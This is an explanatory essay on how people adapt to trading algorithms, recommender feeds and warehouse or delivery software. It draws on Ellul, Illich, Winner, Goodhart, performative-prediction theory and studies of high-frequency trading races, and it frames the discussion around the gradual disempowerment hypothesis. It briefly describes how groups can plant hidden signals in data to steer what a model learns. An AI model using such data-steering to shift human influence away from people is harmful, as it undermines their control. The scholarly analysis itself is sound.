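# When automated systems become environments: how people adapted to trading algorithms, recommender systems and logistics automation, and what this implies for gradual disempowerment

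## What makes an automated system an environment and not a tool?

An automated system makes decisions by fixed rules or learned patterns, without a person approving each one. Over the past few decades, firms have automated much of the trading on financial markets, the choice of what people see online, and the movement of goods through warehouses and streets. The firms acquired these systems as tools, to trade faster or ship more cheaply. For many other people, the systems became more like an environment, something they did not choose but learned to work around.

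How people made that adjustment bears on a newer question about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on behalf of a person or firm. An agent economy is economic activity in which AI agents buy, sell, negotiate or hire, largely with one another. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without hostile machines or any single leap in capability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques this scenario. Much depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of a social system to serve people because it needs their work and cooperation.

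### Three cases

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or size of orders. Banks, funds and specialised trading firms each run their own programs, and an exchange runs the computers that match buy and sell orders. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within millionths or thousandths of a second. Algorithmic trading affects a day trader at home, a pension fund with a large block of shares to sell and a company with a stock market listing, even if they own no trading software, because these programs help set the prices they get.

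A recommender system is software that a service runs to choose and order what each user sees. YouTube ranks videos, Spotify suggests songs, and a shopping site decides which kettles to list first. The ranking affects users, but it has a greater effect on the people whose income depends on it. If the ranking changes, a video maker, a newspaper or a kettle manufacturer can do the same work as last month and reach a tenth as many people.

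In logistics, warehouse software determines where each item is stored, which worker handles it next and how long the task should take. Dispatch algorithms assign jobs, deadlines and often pay to drivers and couriers. Retailers, delivery companies and ride-hailing companies run these systems. Warehouse pickers (the workers who take ordered goods off the shelves), drivers and couriers live with them, as do restaurant owners whose orders are waiting for a courier.

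### Three conditions and one warehouse

An automated system is an environment for a person when it affects her results whether or not she chooses to use it, she cannot change it alone, and it has regularities that she plans around. A pocket calculator fails the first condition because it does not affect people who don't use it. A spreadsheet that its user can rewrite fails the second. A system that behaved at random would fail the third, since people would have nothing to adapt to even if it hurt them.

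In some warehouses, small robots carry shelves to a work station and a screen shows the picker which item to lift. The system is a tool for the retailer, which bought it to ship more parcels per hour. The retailer's engineers can change the target rate or the order of tasks, or replace the system if it disappoints. For the picker, the system meets all three conditions for an environment. The order and pace of tasks shape her day and her performance record, whatever she thinks of them. She cannot change the target rate. She learns which hours are busy and how long a gap between items will bring a manager over, and she times her breaks accordingly.

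She chose the job, but she cannot keep it and decline the software, and resigning does not get her away from such software if the other large employers nearby run something similar. Her shift manager has some control, and can override a single assignment but not the target. Even the retailer may lease the software from a supplier that makes updates the retailer didn't request. Whether the warehouse system is a tool or an environment therefore depends on which person or company one is considering. *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) makes the same observation about cities, where a child grows up among systems "that have a different meaning for their designers than for their clients".

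A tax code and a housing market also meet all three conditions, so the definition isn't limited to software. But a legislature normally debates a tax code and publishes it, while a firm can change a ranking rule overnight, apply it differently to each person and announce nothing. Because firms can do this, the regularities are harder to learn, and what people learn goes out of date sooner.

### Systems with and without an operator

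An operator is the firm or body that runs an automated system and can change its rules. Feeds and dispatch apps have operators, but a market of many competing algorithms is a system without an operator, meaning that nobody sets its overall behaviour. Although each trading firm controls its own program and the exchange controls the matching rules, price movements result from all the programs reacting to one another.

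The difference determines whom people can usefully complain to. A courier who thinks the pay per job is too low knows which company sets it, and that company could raise it for every courier at once. A trading firm that thinks the market has become too fast can slow down its own program, but it will then mostly lose trades to firms that did not. Slowing the whole market requires an exchange or a regulator to impose a rule on every firm, and even they can only set the rules the programs trade under and cannot choose the outcome.

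An operator's power to change the rules also has limits. A delivery company that doubled its couriers' pay, for example, might lose its customers to a rival. The same power lets an operator respond to people's adaptations with new rules. Theorists study this back-and-forth under the name of performative prediction, meaning a prediction whose use changes the behaviour it predicts.

### Five responses

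People in such an environment can comply with it, exploit its rules, delegate to a machine of their own, leave, or press for change. A warehouse picker who keeps to the pace on the screen is complying. A video maker who stretches a five-minute explanation to twelve minutes, believing that the feed rewards long viewing, is exploiting the rules. A pension fund delegates when it uses a program to sell a block of shares in small pieces, so that faster traders have more difficulty detecting the full order. A courier who deletes the app and takes a job in a shop has left. Drivers who sue to obtain the formula behind their pay are pressing for change. These responses overlap, and one person may use several in a week.

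The economist Albert Hirschman named the last two "exit" and "voice" in 1970. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) describes them as alternative responses to an unsatisfactory relationship, though people can combine them. Exit means withdrawing from the relationship, and voice means trying to improve it through communication. Hirschman's archetype of exit is the market.

Exit and voice need some care when applied to an unhappy picker. *Hirschman and Voice* points out that Hirschman applied voice largely to customers and to members of organisations such as clubs, and did not use it to explain how employees behave inside firms. When a customer leaves, the firm loses a sale, but when a picker leaves, she loses her wage and the firm has to replace her. Where replacements are plentiful, her exit puts little pressure on anyone. Voice requires somebody who can act on it, and a market without an operator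 has no such person. Exit and voice also leave out people who stay and adjust by complying, exploiting the rules or delegating. These responses change what the person does but leave the system's rules as they were.

### Older accounts of technology as surroundings

The idea that technology could turn from a tool into an environment is much older than recommender feeds. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Technological System*, a study of what he called technique, the whole body of efficient methods, organisational as well as mechanical. Modern people, he wrote, no longer need to recognise the signs of coming weather, but they do need to know what traffic signals mean. He argued that technology, once a stock of resources for occasional use, had become a milieu, "exacting adaptations like those once demanded by the natural environment".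 The third condition above is close to this. Ellul saw that people study a technical milieu much as their ancestors studied a forest, first to survive in it and then to get something out of it.

He then went further, claiming that technology was "our one and only living environment" and that nobody remained outside it to steer. The state was already technological, he argued, and the people were half a century behind. Public opinion could not act as a check either, because technology had formed it in advance. He offered car engines as proof. Manufacturers could cap their power and save lives, he said, yet no one seemed to have considered it, because a public that knew fast cars were possible would insist on having them. But the European Union has since required speed limiters on heavy lorries, which shows that a political body can override a technical possibility. His argument also can't be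 tested against evidence, because it counts every act of resistance as another product of the system. And by treating everyone as inside the system in the same way, it ignores the question of whom the system is an environment for, and so misses the difference between a retailer and a warehouse picker.

Illich, a priest turned social critic, explained more exactly how a system affects people who never chose it. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand controls a market, but a thirsty person who finds only Coca-Cola on sale can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, a whole type of product becomes so dominant that it shuts out what people used to do for themselves. His main example is the car. Once a city has spread out along its highways, walking is no longer a practical way to cross it, even for people who never bought a car. Illich recalled that in Mexico, rough trucks on dirt roads once carried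 a peasant and his pig to market together. After the highways came, the peasant either took the bus without the pig or sold it to a trucker.

Illich also explained why such an arrangement lasts when many people dislike it. More people object to cars than to driving them, because each driver thinks the harm done by one car is trivial. He distrusted partial reform because when consumers win safer cars and better roads, everyone becomes more dependent on cars and walkers are worse off. By the same reasoning, people who press the operator of an automated system for improvements may deepen their dependence on it. Illich's remedies are much weaker than his diagnosis. He held that laypeople could diagnose and treat most curable sickness, and that protection from radical monopoly depended on a political consensus against growth. He gave little weight to what people gained from hospitals and highways,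 so he could not say when those gains justified the dependence.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how technology can change what people want. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". We usually think of using a tool as choosing it for a purpose and judging the result against that purpose. Winner thought that large systems rarely work this way, because hardly anyone follows the process from beginning to end. Most people only consume the finished product, a passive relation that he called "utilization" to distinguish it from use. Meanwhile, the standards applied to machinery, such as speed and measurable output, spread into parts of life where people would once have found them out of place.

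His best example is the machine-scored school test. The test can register only what fits into pencil marks on an answer sheet. Students and teachers learn this, final-year pupils spend much of their time practising for it, and writing declines because the test does not measure it. The example is persuasive, but it runs two things together. A pupil who drills multiple-choice questions in order to get into college has changed her behaviour and kept her goal. Reverse adaptation proper requires that she, or her school, comes to regard a high score as what education is. The second claim needs evidence about wants, and the hours spent drilling do not supply it. (Philosophers use a neighbouring term, adaptive preferences, for wants that have changed to fit what is available.)

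Winner was more careful than Ellul about the limits of his claims. He accepted that someone is at the wheel, arguing only that the relation between driver and car is stranger than people assume, and he did not think his patterns were universal. His prose is less careful. It describes systems that look for new missions or invent crises to justify their growth, but his examples are NASA and the Department of Defense, where officials with budgets to defend made those choices.

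In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Enveloping the World*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) extended the word to the practice of rebuilding surroundings so that a limited machine can succeed in them. A dishwasher's envelope is a sealed box with racks, and industrial robots had theirs built inside factories. Floridi claimed that the practice had since spread beyond factories. One of his examples was financial markets, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and software can decide and act in fractions of a second. The dishwasher also shows why the practice is useful. As Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his later work explains, the machine gets plates as clean as a person would at a sink, but it uses a drastically different process and needs no intelligence.

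Floridi's account adds a cause that the earlier writers lacked. People end up adjusting to machines partly because somebody found it easier to simplify the world than to improve the machine. Floridi left open whether people would end up having to adapt to their technologies because nothing else worked as well, or at all. His evidence that the trend reaches every aspect of reality is thin. He lists things that are growing in number, such as sensors, devices and documents, but their number does not measure how far people have had to change. Better machines can also reduce the need for an envelope, the simplified setting built around a machine, because a machine that can work in an untidy room needs less simplification.

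### The charge of technological determinism

Critics fault this tradition for technological determinism, which, according to *Machinations on Politics and Technology*, ascribes to technology an "autonomous and decisive historical force". They object partly on evidence, since constructivist scholars, who study how engineers, firms and users shape a device, find people making choices where a determinist would expect only one possible outcome. The objection is also political, because democratic control of the economy is impossible if modern technology has imperatives of its own. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, credits the constructivists with freeing the study of technology from such "vaunted imperatives". The historian Jill Lepore objects that talk of technology driving change hides the people who exercise power through it.

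The media scholar John Durham Peters replies that the label "determinist" mostly serves to end conversations. Almost nobody claims to be one. In *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, he counts the word among the insults that scholars invent for one another, and he argues that fear of it keeps them from asking large questions about what technology does. "The abuse does not ruin the use," he writes. This is a fair defense of asking those questions, but it doesn't support any particular answer, and Ellul's claim that no one can steer remains unproved.

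Lepore's objection is easier to meet. An account can show who holds power by naming the operator and specifying who could change which rule. Where there is no operator, or where rivals punish any operator who departs from common practice, competition can push everyone in one direction even if each participant chooses freely and no machine has a will of its own. Constructivists tend to prefer small studies, and *Machinations on Politics and Technology* notes that the case for human agency gets harder to make over larger areas and longer periods. This matters here because most evidence about how people adapt to automated systems comes from single warehouses, platforms or exchanges, where individual choices are easiest to see, whereas gradual disempowerment is a claim about whole societies over many years.

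## What happens to a system when people adapt to it?

An operator has to judge people by things it can measure, such as minutes per delivery or seconds of video watched. When people learn which measurements count, they change their behaviour, and the measurements no longer indicate what they used to. The operator adjusts its system to the new behaviour, people adjust again, and the cycle continues. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have built mathematical models of this cycle that help explain where it settles and why an operator may see nothing wrong with a result that leaves people worse off.

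Social scientists described the problem much earlier. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that using a measure as a target also distorts the activity being measured, as in Winner's example of the school test. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes.

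### Gaming and improvement

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues modelled a single round of the loop. In their opening example, a school knows that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, so it uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents who hear about the rule can cheaply buy books that nobody will read. In the model, a person has features x, the facts about her that the operator can see. The operator announces a rule f. She can change her features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she picks the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible. She adapts if the better result is worth more to her than the trouble of getting it.

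Suppose admission is worth 2 units to a family and each extra book costs 0.03. Parents will then buy up to 66 books to get in. A school that wants only the families who started with at least 100 books can allow for this by demanding 166. Families with 100 will buy the other 66, and families with 99, who would need 67, will give up. The school's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had gamed the rule, but many of the families it wanted have had to buy useless books. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines social burden as the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted, and finds a trade-off between this burden and the operator's accuracy.

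Hardt and colleagues doubt that hiding a rule prevents gaming for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions. They instead designed a rule that anticipates gaming. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard rule even when there was only a little gaming. But they modeled the spammers' costs and responses, so the test doesn't measure how real spammers adapt.

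Adapting to a rule can improve people or only raise their scores. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a company whose hiring software counts open-source contributions, meaning code that applicants have published for anyone to use. An applicant responds by writing more of it. If writing such code makes people better engineers, she has improved. If good engineers merely happen to write more of it, she has only raised her score, which is gaming. The researchers prove that designing a rule that reliably produces improvement is as hard as working out what causes what.

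Checking whether the rule uses a cause or a symptom isn't enough, because people may change the symptom by changing the cause. For example, a low resting heart rate is a symptom of fitness, but if an insurer rewards it, exercise may be the easiest way to get it.

The choice of rule matters too. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) discuss a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating earns more points than study. If both count equally, an hour of study earns 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying earns 3. But if cheating and copying added 5 points an hour, a student who split her time between them would beat the studious one on both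 measures, and no sensible grading scheme could make study the better choice. They show that, in general, an evaluator can get the effort it wants only if people cannot score higher by putting that effort into something else.

"Improvement" here means improvement in whatever the operator is trying to measure. By a delivery platform's standard, a courier who rides faster has improved, whether or not the ride was safe. But people can gain too. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that when the features cause the outcome, people may end up better off in the long run under an operator that anticipates their responses, even if they feel worse off at first.

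### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Operators usually keep retraining their models on new data from people who have already adapted. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such feedback made economic forecasting impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast could still come true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in the survey *Performative Prediction*, the argument assumes only that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If a forecast of 0 per cent produces an outcome above 0, and a forecast of 100 per cent produces one below 100, then some forecast in between must match its own outcome.

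Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in the paper that founded the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Deploying a model with parameters θ changes what people do and so produces the data D(θ). Retraining means finding the model with the smallest average error on the latest data, deploying it, collecting new data and repeating. A stable point is a model that fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model does, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

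They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, given an error measure with a suitably smooth and curved shape. The symbols have these meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ is how sharply the error curves upward as the model moves away from the best fit. When γ is large, a shift in the data moves the best fit only a little.
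- β is how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the error, and so push the best fit somewhere new.

After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times its previous value. The condition makes that fraction smaller than one, so the distance keeps shrinking. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app that every driver obeyed could do something similar, sending everyone to the empty road and then back again when it filled up.

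We would have to observe real people to know whether they respond weakly enough to meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues started their simulations from real credit data but programmed the applicants' responses themselves.

### A delivery deadline

A hypothetical delivery platform sets its deadline to the average delivery time it last observed. Couriers speed up when the deadline is tighter, taking an average of 20 minutes plus half the deadline. If the first deadline is 60 minutes, couriers take 50, so the next deadline is 50. They then take 45, and the deadline after that is 45. The deadline keeps falling towards 40 minutes, the only deadline that equals the average time couriers take under it.

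In the theorem's terms, the deadline is the model θ and the delivery times are the data. Cutting the deadline by a minute cuts the delivery time by half a minute, so ε is 0.5. If the platform measures error as the squared difference between deadline and delivery time, γ and β are equal and the condition is that ε is below 1. The gap to 40 minutes halves every round, from 20 minutes to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

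Rain, roadworks and busy kitchens also affect whether real couriers meet their deadlines. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can still work when the data are more sensitive to the model, provided the model causes only part of the change in the data, although the outside changes keep moving the stable point.

At 40 minutes the platform's forecast is accurate. The couriers, who at first finished 10 minutes early, now have no time to spare, and if individual trips vary evenly around the average, half the trips are late. The calculation leaves out whether couriers got faster by finding better routes or by riding through red lights, and whether their pay changed, so an accurate forecast is no evidence that they are better or worse off. The new data also give the platform no reason to reconsider its forecast, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points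 to echo chambers.

### Learning and steering

An operator can reduce its errors by learning (fitting its model more closely to people as they are) or by steering (moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict). Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but an example with borrowers and invented numbers is easier to follow.

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of borrowers, and 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. The bank charges more interest where it predicts more risk, which makes default more likely. For every 10 points that its prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the true rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The stable predictions are 75 and 25 per cent, which match the default rates they produce. Yet the bank's average squared error is smaller if it predicts 83 and 17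 per cent. The true rates are then about 77 and 23 per cent, so the predictions no longer match them, but each borrower's outcome is easier to predict because the rates are more extreme.

A stable point can even be the worst outcome for the operator. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error after deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an operator can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however those predictions influence people, but that they may explain none of the variation between people. For example, schools might predict that every pupil has an even chance of graduating, treat them all accordingly, and then see exactly half of them graduate.

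Sometimes a prediction is useful because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings worked, more of those pupils would stay, and more of the predictions would be wrong.

### How far an operator can move people

An operator can steer people only if they respond to the changes it makes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of how much an operator can change what people do, which they call performative power. For each change f that the operator could make, an investigator compares what each person u does now, z(u), with what that person would do after the change, z_f(u), and averages the differences across people. Performative power is the largest of these averages. The investigator chooses how to measure a difference, for example in hours watched or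 in the cost of remaking a video.

If the delivery platform in the example could set any deadline from 30 to 60 minutes, its performative power would be 10 minutes. A 30-minute deadline would cut the average delivery time from 40 minutes to 35, while a 60-minute deadline would raise it from 40 to 50, which is the larger change. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a high value means that the platform could help couriers a good deal as well as hurt them.

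Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator with little performative power has little to gain from steering people, and may as well fit its model to the data it has. In their analysis of strategic classification, people will put up with burdens until the service is no better for them than their next best option. A monopoly therefore has the most power, especially if it can set a different rule for each person, and good alternatives reduce an operator's power. If two firms offer identical services and people always take the better deal, each firm's power can fall to zero. But a courier who would lose her ratings by changing apps can't switch that freely.

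Investigators can estimate performative power without deciding what market a firm is in. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. They combine a cautious version of that figure with assumed traffic shares and calculate that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the traffic to a competing shopping-comparison site.

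The same theory also describes something close to a system without an operator. When many similar firms share a population, each has too little power to steer it, so each fits its model to data that all of them have helped to produce. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of firms grows, the market approaches a stable point that no firm chose and none can shift alone. If the firms colluded, they would have the power of a monopoly.

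### What the basic models leave out

Strategic classification assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that its conclusions are fragile, because stable points can disappear if even some people do not respond strategically. Strategic classification also assumes that each person responds only to the rule, whereas models of competing creators let people respond to one another.

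In the basic version of performative prediction, D(θ) depends only on the current θ. A courier would react to a 40-minute deadline the same way in her fifth year as in her first week, so this version can't represent preferences that change with experience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) lets users choose what to engage with in order to train the algorithm, but it also keeps their preferences fixed.

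Researchers have paid more attention to people leaving a system. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), people's willingness to use a service depends on how accurate its predictions are for them, and the operator retrains on whoever remains. The service's accuracy could then rise partly because the people it served badly have left. Hirschman saw exit as a signal to the firm, but here it also removes the data that would have revealed the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues analyse a related problem. In the worst case, an app's predictions come true among its existing users but fail in the wider population, so its own records make it look better than it is. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) adds habit and brand loyalty, which can keep people on a platform whose model serves them poorly.

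A group of people can change what a model learns, though one person rarely can. In a theorem by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the group's members add a rare signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the result they want the model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the population, and the signal otherwise occurs in a share ξ of cases, the signal produces the desired result with probability at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α. A group of 1 per cent, with a signal that otherwise appears once in a thousand cases, would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the operator trains on the data without looking for such signals. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups with different sizes and aims, though its tests use simulations and edited census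 data, not real campaigns.

Operators also affect one another. Suppose two delivery platforms share the same couriers, and a looser deadline on one slows deliveries on both. Each platform's average delivery time is 8 minutes, plus half of its own deadline, plus 0.3 of its rival's. If each platform keeps resetting its deadline to its latest average time, both deadlines settle at 40 minutes. If the 0.3 rises to 0.6, couriers respond to each platform's own deadline just as before, and either deadline would still settle if the other stayed fixed. But when both platforms adjust, deadlines that start at 60 minutes rise to 74, then 89, and keep rising.

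*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) derives a general condition for retraining to converge. It uses a matrix of how strongly each operator's model can shift every other operator's best model. The matrix's spectral radius measures how much the whole network amplifies a disturbance in the long run, and is 0.8 in the first delivery case and 1.1 in the second. Retraining always converges if the radius is below one, but there is no general guarantee above one. The paper constructs systems above one in which losses rise steadily for a time under any retraining rule, so long as each operator has only local information.

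*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a weaker kind of stability holds under looser conditions. If several operators, such as navigation apps, each learn well enough to perform as well as the best single model in hindsight, the whole history of their models is stable on average. But the models in use on a given day, which drivers have to plan around, may never settle.

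## How did traders adapt to trading algorithms?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades in financial markets. Computers now match nearly all trades in shares, futures and currencies, and programs send many of the orders. Trading firms have no operator to appeal to, so they plan around each other's programs, as does a pension fund that only wants to buy some shares. Most of these investors adapted by automating more of their own work, either to react faster than others or to hide their trades from them.

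### How a race works

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell a share, with the price and number of shares for each. Suppose the highest offer to buy is £10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.02. The 2p gap is called the spread. Anyone who buys immediately pays £10.02, and anyone who sells immediately gets £10.00. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, and it earns the spread when it does both. When two offers have the same price, the exchange fills the older one first.

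Large buyers also push up the price they pay, an effect called price impact. If sellers are offering 1,000 shares at £10.02, 1,000 at £10.03 and 1,000 at £10.05, a fund that buys all 3,000 pays an average of about £10.033. Some of the increase may last, because other traders suspect that a heavy buyer knows something good about the company and raise their own prices.

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response. It matters most when news makes an offer out of date:

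1. A price in Chicago jumps, and every fast firm can work out that the share in London is now worth £10.10.
2. The market maker still offering shares at £10.02 sends a message to cancel. At almost the same moment, other firms send orders to buy at £10.02.
3. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. If a buyer's message comes first, that firm gains 8p a share at the market maker's expense. If the cancellation comes first, the buyers get nothing.
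4. Market makers expect to lose some of these races, so they set a wider spread, which all investors pay.

A trading firm can beat its rivals to a trade by being slightly faster, even if it knows nothing they don't, so firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would all save money if none of them paid for speed, but the first to stop would lose trades to faster rivals. An exchange could remove the reward for being slightly faster by processing orders in batches.

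### What the races cost

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but leave out the messages that failed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used records that include them. Britain's financial regulator had obtained these records, about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, from the London Stock Exchange. The paper counted a race when at least two traders went for the same price at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The cutoff for "nearly the same time" averaged 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

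The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. About 4 per cent of the time, the winner's message had arrived later, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average prize was about £2, and roughly one race in five lost money.

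Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of race wins and 87 per cent of losses. They took about 80 per cent of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42 per cent of them. Much of the racing was therefore these six firms picking off other traders' offers.

Profits from races came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £4.20 per £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about this, but that it adds up for large investors. They estimate that ending the races would make it 17 per cent cheaper to trade immediately. That estimate ranged from 7 to 42 per cent across the definitions of a race they tried, which varied how close together messages had to be and how many traders had to take part.

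The London results imply that race profits in share trading worldwide were about $5 billion in 2018, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and about $7 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy. These estimates cover only shares and assume that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. The 2026 survey of market microstructure still relies on the London study for its evidence on races.

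More recent data show how fast trading has become, though not what the races cost. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) followed one futures contract on the Chicago exchange CME for more than a year. The exchange's computers often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The activity after trades looks like racing, but Maciejewski doesn't try to establish why the orders arrived so close together.

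*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines cryptocurrency traders who profit from price differences by making linked trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the first trade and the second fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, while the profit from each sequence shrank. The paper suggests that competition explains both changes, which would mean that traders were paying for more speed while earning less each time they used it.

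### Hiding a large order

A pension fund that wants to trade 200,000 shares needs to avoid revealing the full order to the whole market. Brokers used to work such orders by hand, looking for people to take the other side. They now offer execution algorithms, which split a "parent" order into many small "child" orders and decide when, where and at what price to send each one. Some aim to match the average price over a period, and others trade a set percentage of market volume.

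Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, obtained records of four such algorithms from a large US broker. Between 2012 and 2016, 961 institutions gave the algorithms 2.3 million parent orders, which they split into more than 300 million child orders. The average parent order was worth $287,000 and took 84 minutes. The algorithms alternated between waiting for someone to accept their price and accepting someone else's, partly to save money and partly to make their trading noisy enough to disguise the parent order.

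The disguise was imperfect. Ten seconds after a program placed a passive child order, which might never lead to a trade, market prices had still moved against it by an average of 0.84 basis points. For aggressive orders, the average was 2.03 basis points. The funds' defence against other people's software therefore produced hundreds of millions of new automated messages which that software could read.

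In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) examined how ten high-frequency firms traded while large investors' orders were under way. They could do this because the Swedish exchange they studied published which firm had made each trade. Four large investors gave them records of their own trading from 2011 to 2013, from which they assembled 5,136 parent orders (large orders carried out as a series of smaller trades). The average parent order was worth $2.2 million and took a little over four hours.

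At first the fast firms took the other side, selling to a fund that was buying. But if the order lasted more than about seven hours, they changed direction and bought too, in larger amounts than they had sold. The pattern fits the theory of back-running, in which traders need time to detect a well-informed buyer and then buy too before the price has finished rising. The researchers also examined similar periods when none of the four investors was trading, to check whether both groups were just responding to the same market conditions. The fast firms traded against price movements in those periods as well, but they did not switch sides.

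The funds appear to have noticed the fast firms joining in, because the funds' share of trading volume then fell by about half. They had been cautious from the start, and it took about three hours for half of what a fund knew to show up in the price. Trading faster would have let a fund buy more before the price rose, but would have made the fund easier to detect.

In a post on the same research, Menkveld compared the average price a fund got with the price when it started trading. The gap was under 10 basis points when fast firms traded against the order and 22 when they traded with it, a difference of more than $2,400 on a $2 million order. This does not prove that the fast firms caused the extra cost, because they tended to join the best-informed orders, where the price would have risen most anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld also point out that human brokers once saw their clients' orders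 directly and could tip off friends, so back-running may be less common now.

The paper also cites two studies with related results. Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast firms in Canada made the same switch from trading against large orders to trading with them. They also found higher costs for large trades that fast firms were less likely to accommodate. Hirschey found that when fast firms bought or sold aggressively in one second, other traders tended to do the same over the next thirty seconds. Fast firms may therefore be anticipating other investors' orders, although the other traders in Hirschey's study included small investors and banks as well as large funds.

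### Who pays more and who pays less

Most studies find that trading algorithms narrow the spread, which is nearly the whole cost for someone buying a few hundred shares. Large investors have benefited less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Putniņš and Barbara, 2020) cites research showing that spreads in the United States fell markedly between 2000 and 2015 while institutions' trading costs did not. The early move from people to computers accounts for much of the fall in spreads, since most of the drop in trading costs came before high-frequency firms became common in the late 2000s.

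Large investors complained about algorithms that seemed harmless on average. To find out why, Putniņš and Barbara used Australian regulatory records that identified every trader. They estimated how each of 187 accounts that traded heavily without holding positions for long affected the cost of large orders. Most of the accounts fell into two groups. Harmful traders added more than ten basis points, which roughly doubled the cost and amounted to about $437 million a year for large orders in the top 200 shares. Helpful traders reduced costs by a similar amount, so the average effect was close to zero.

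With 187 accounts, a few would look harmful by chance alone, so the researchers used simulations to allow for this. They found no sign that faster traders did more harm. A large order can take hours or days, so even a slow program has time to exploit it. Some harmful traders didn't intend harm and were just acting on the same signals as the fund. Fast firms do impose a cost through races, as the London data show, but a fund worried about a day-long order has more to gain from concealing it than from avoiding fast traders.

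Some large investors have instead moved part of their trading away from the public order book to dark pools and closing auctions. Dark pools do not display orders before they are traded. Closing auctions collect orders at the end of the day and fill them at a single price, so arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. Putniņš and Barbara report that institutions increasingly rely on both, and that the market share of both has grown substantially. Moving trades this way is a less drastic step than giving up trading, but it doesn't let a fund avoid the algorithms entirely.

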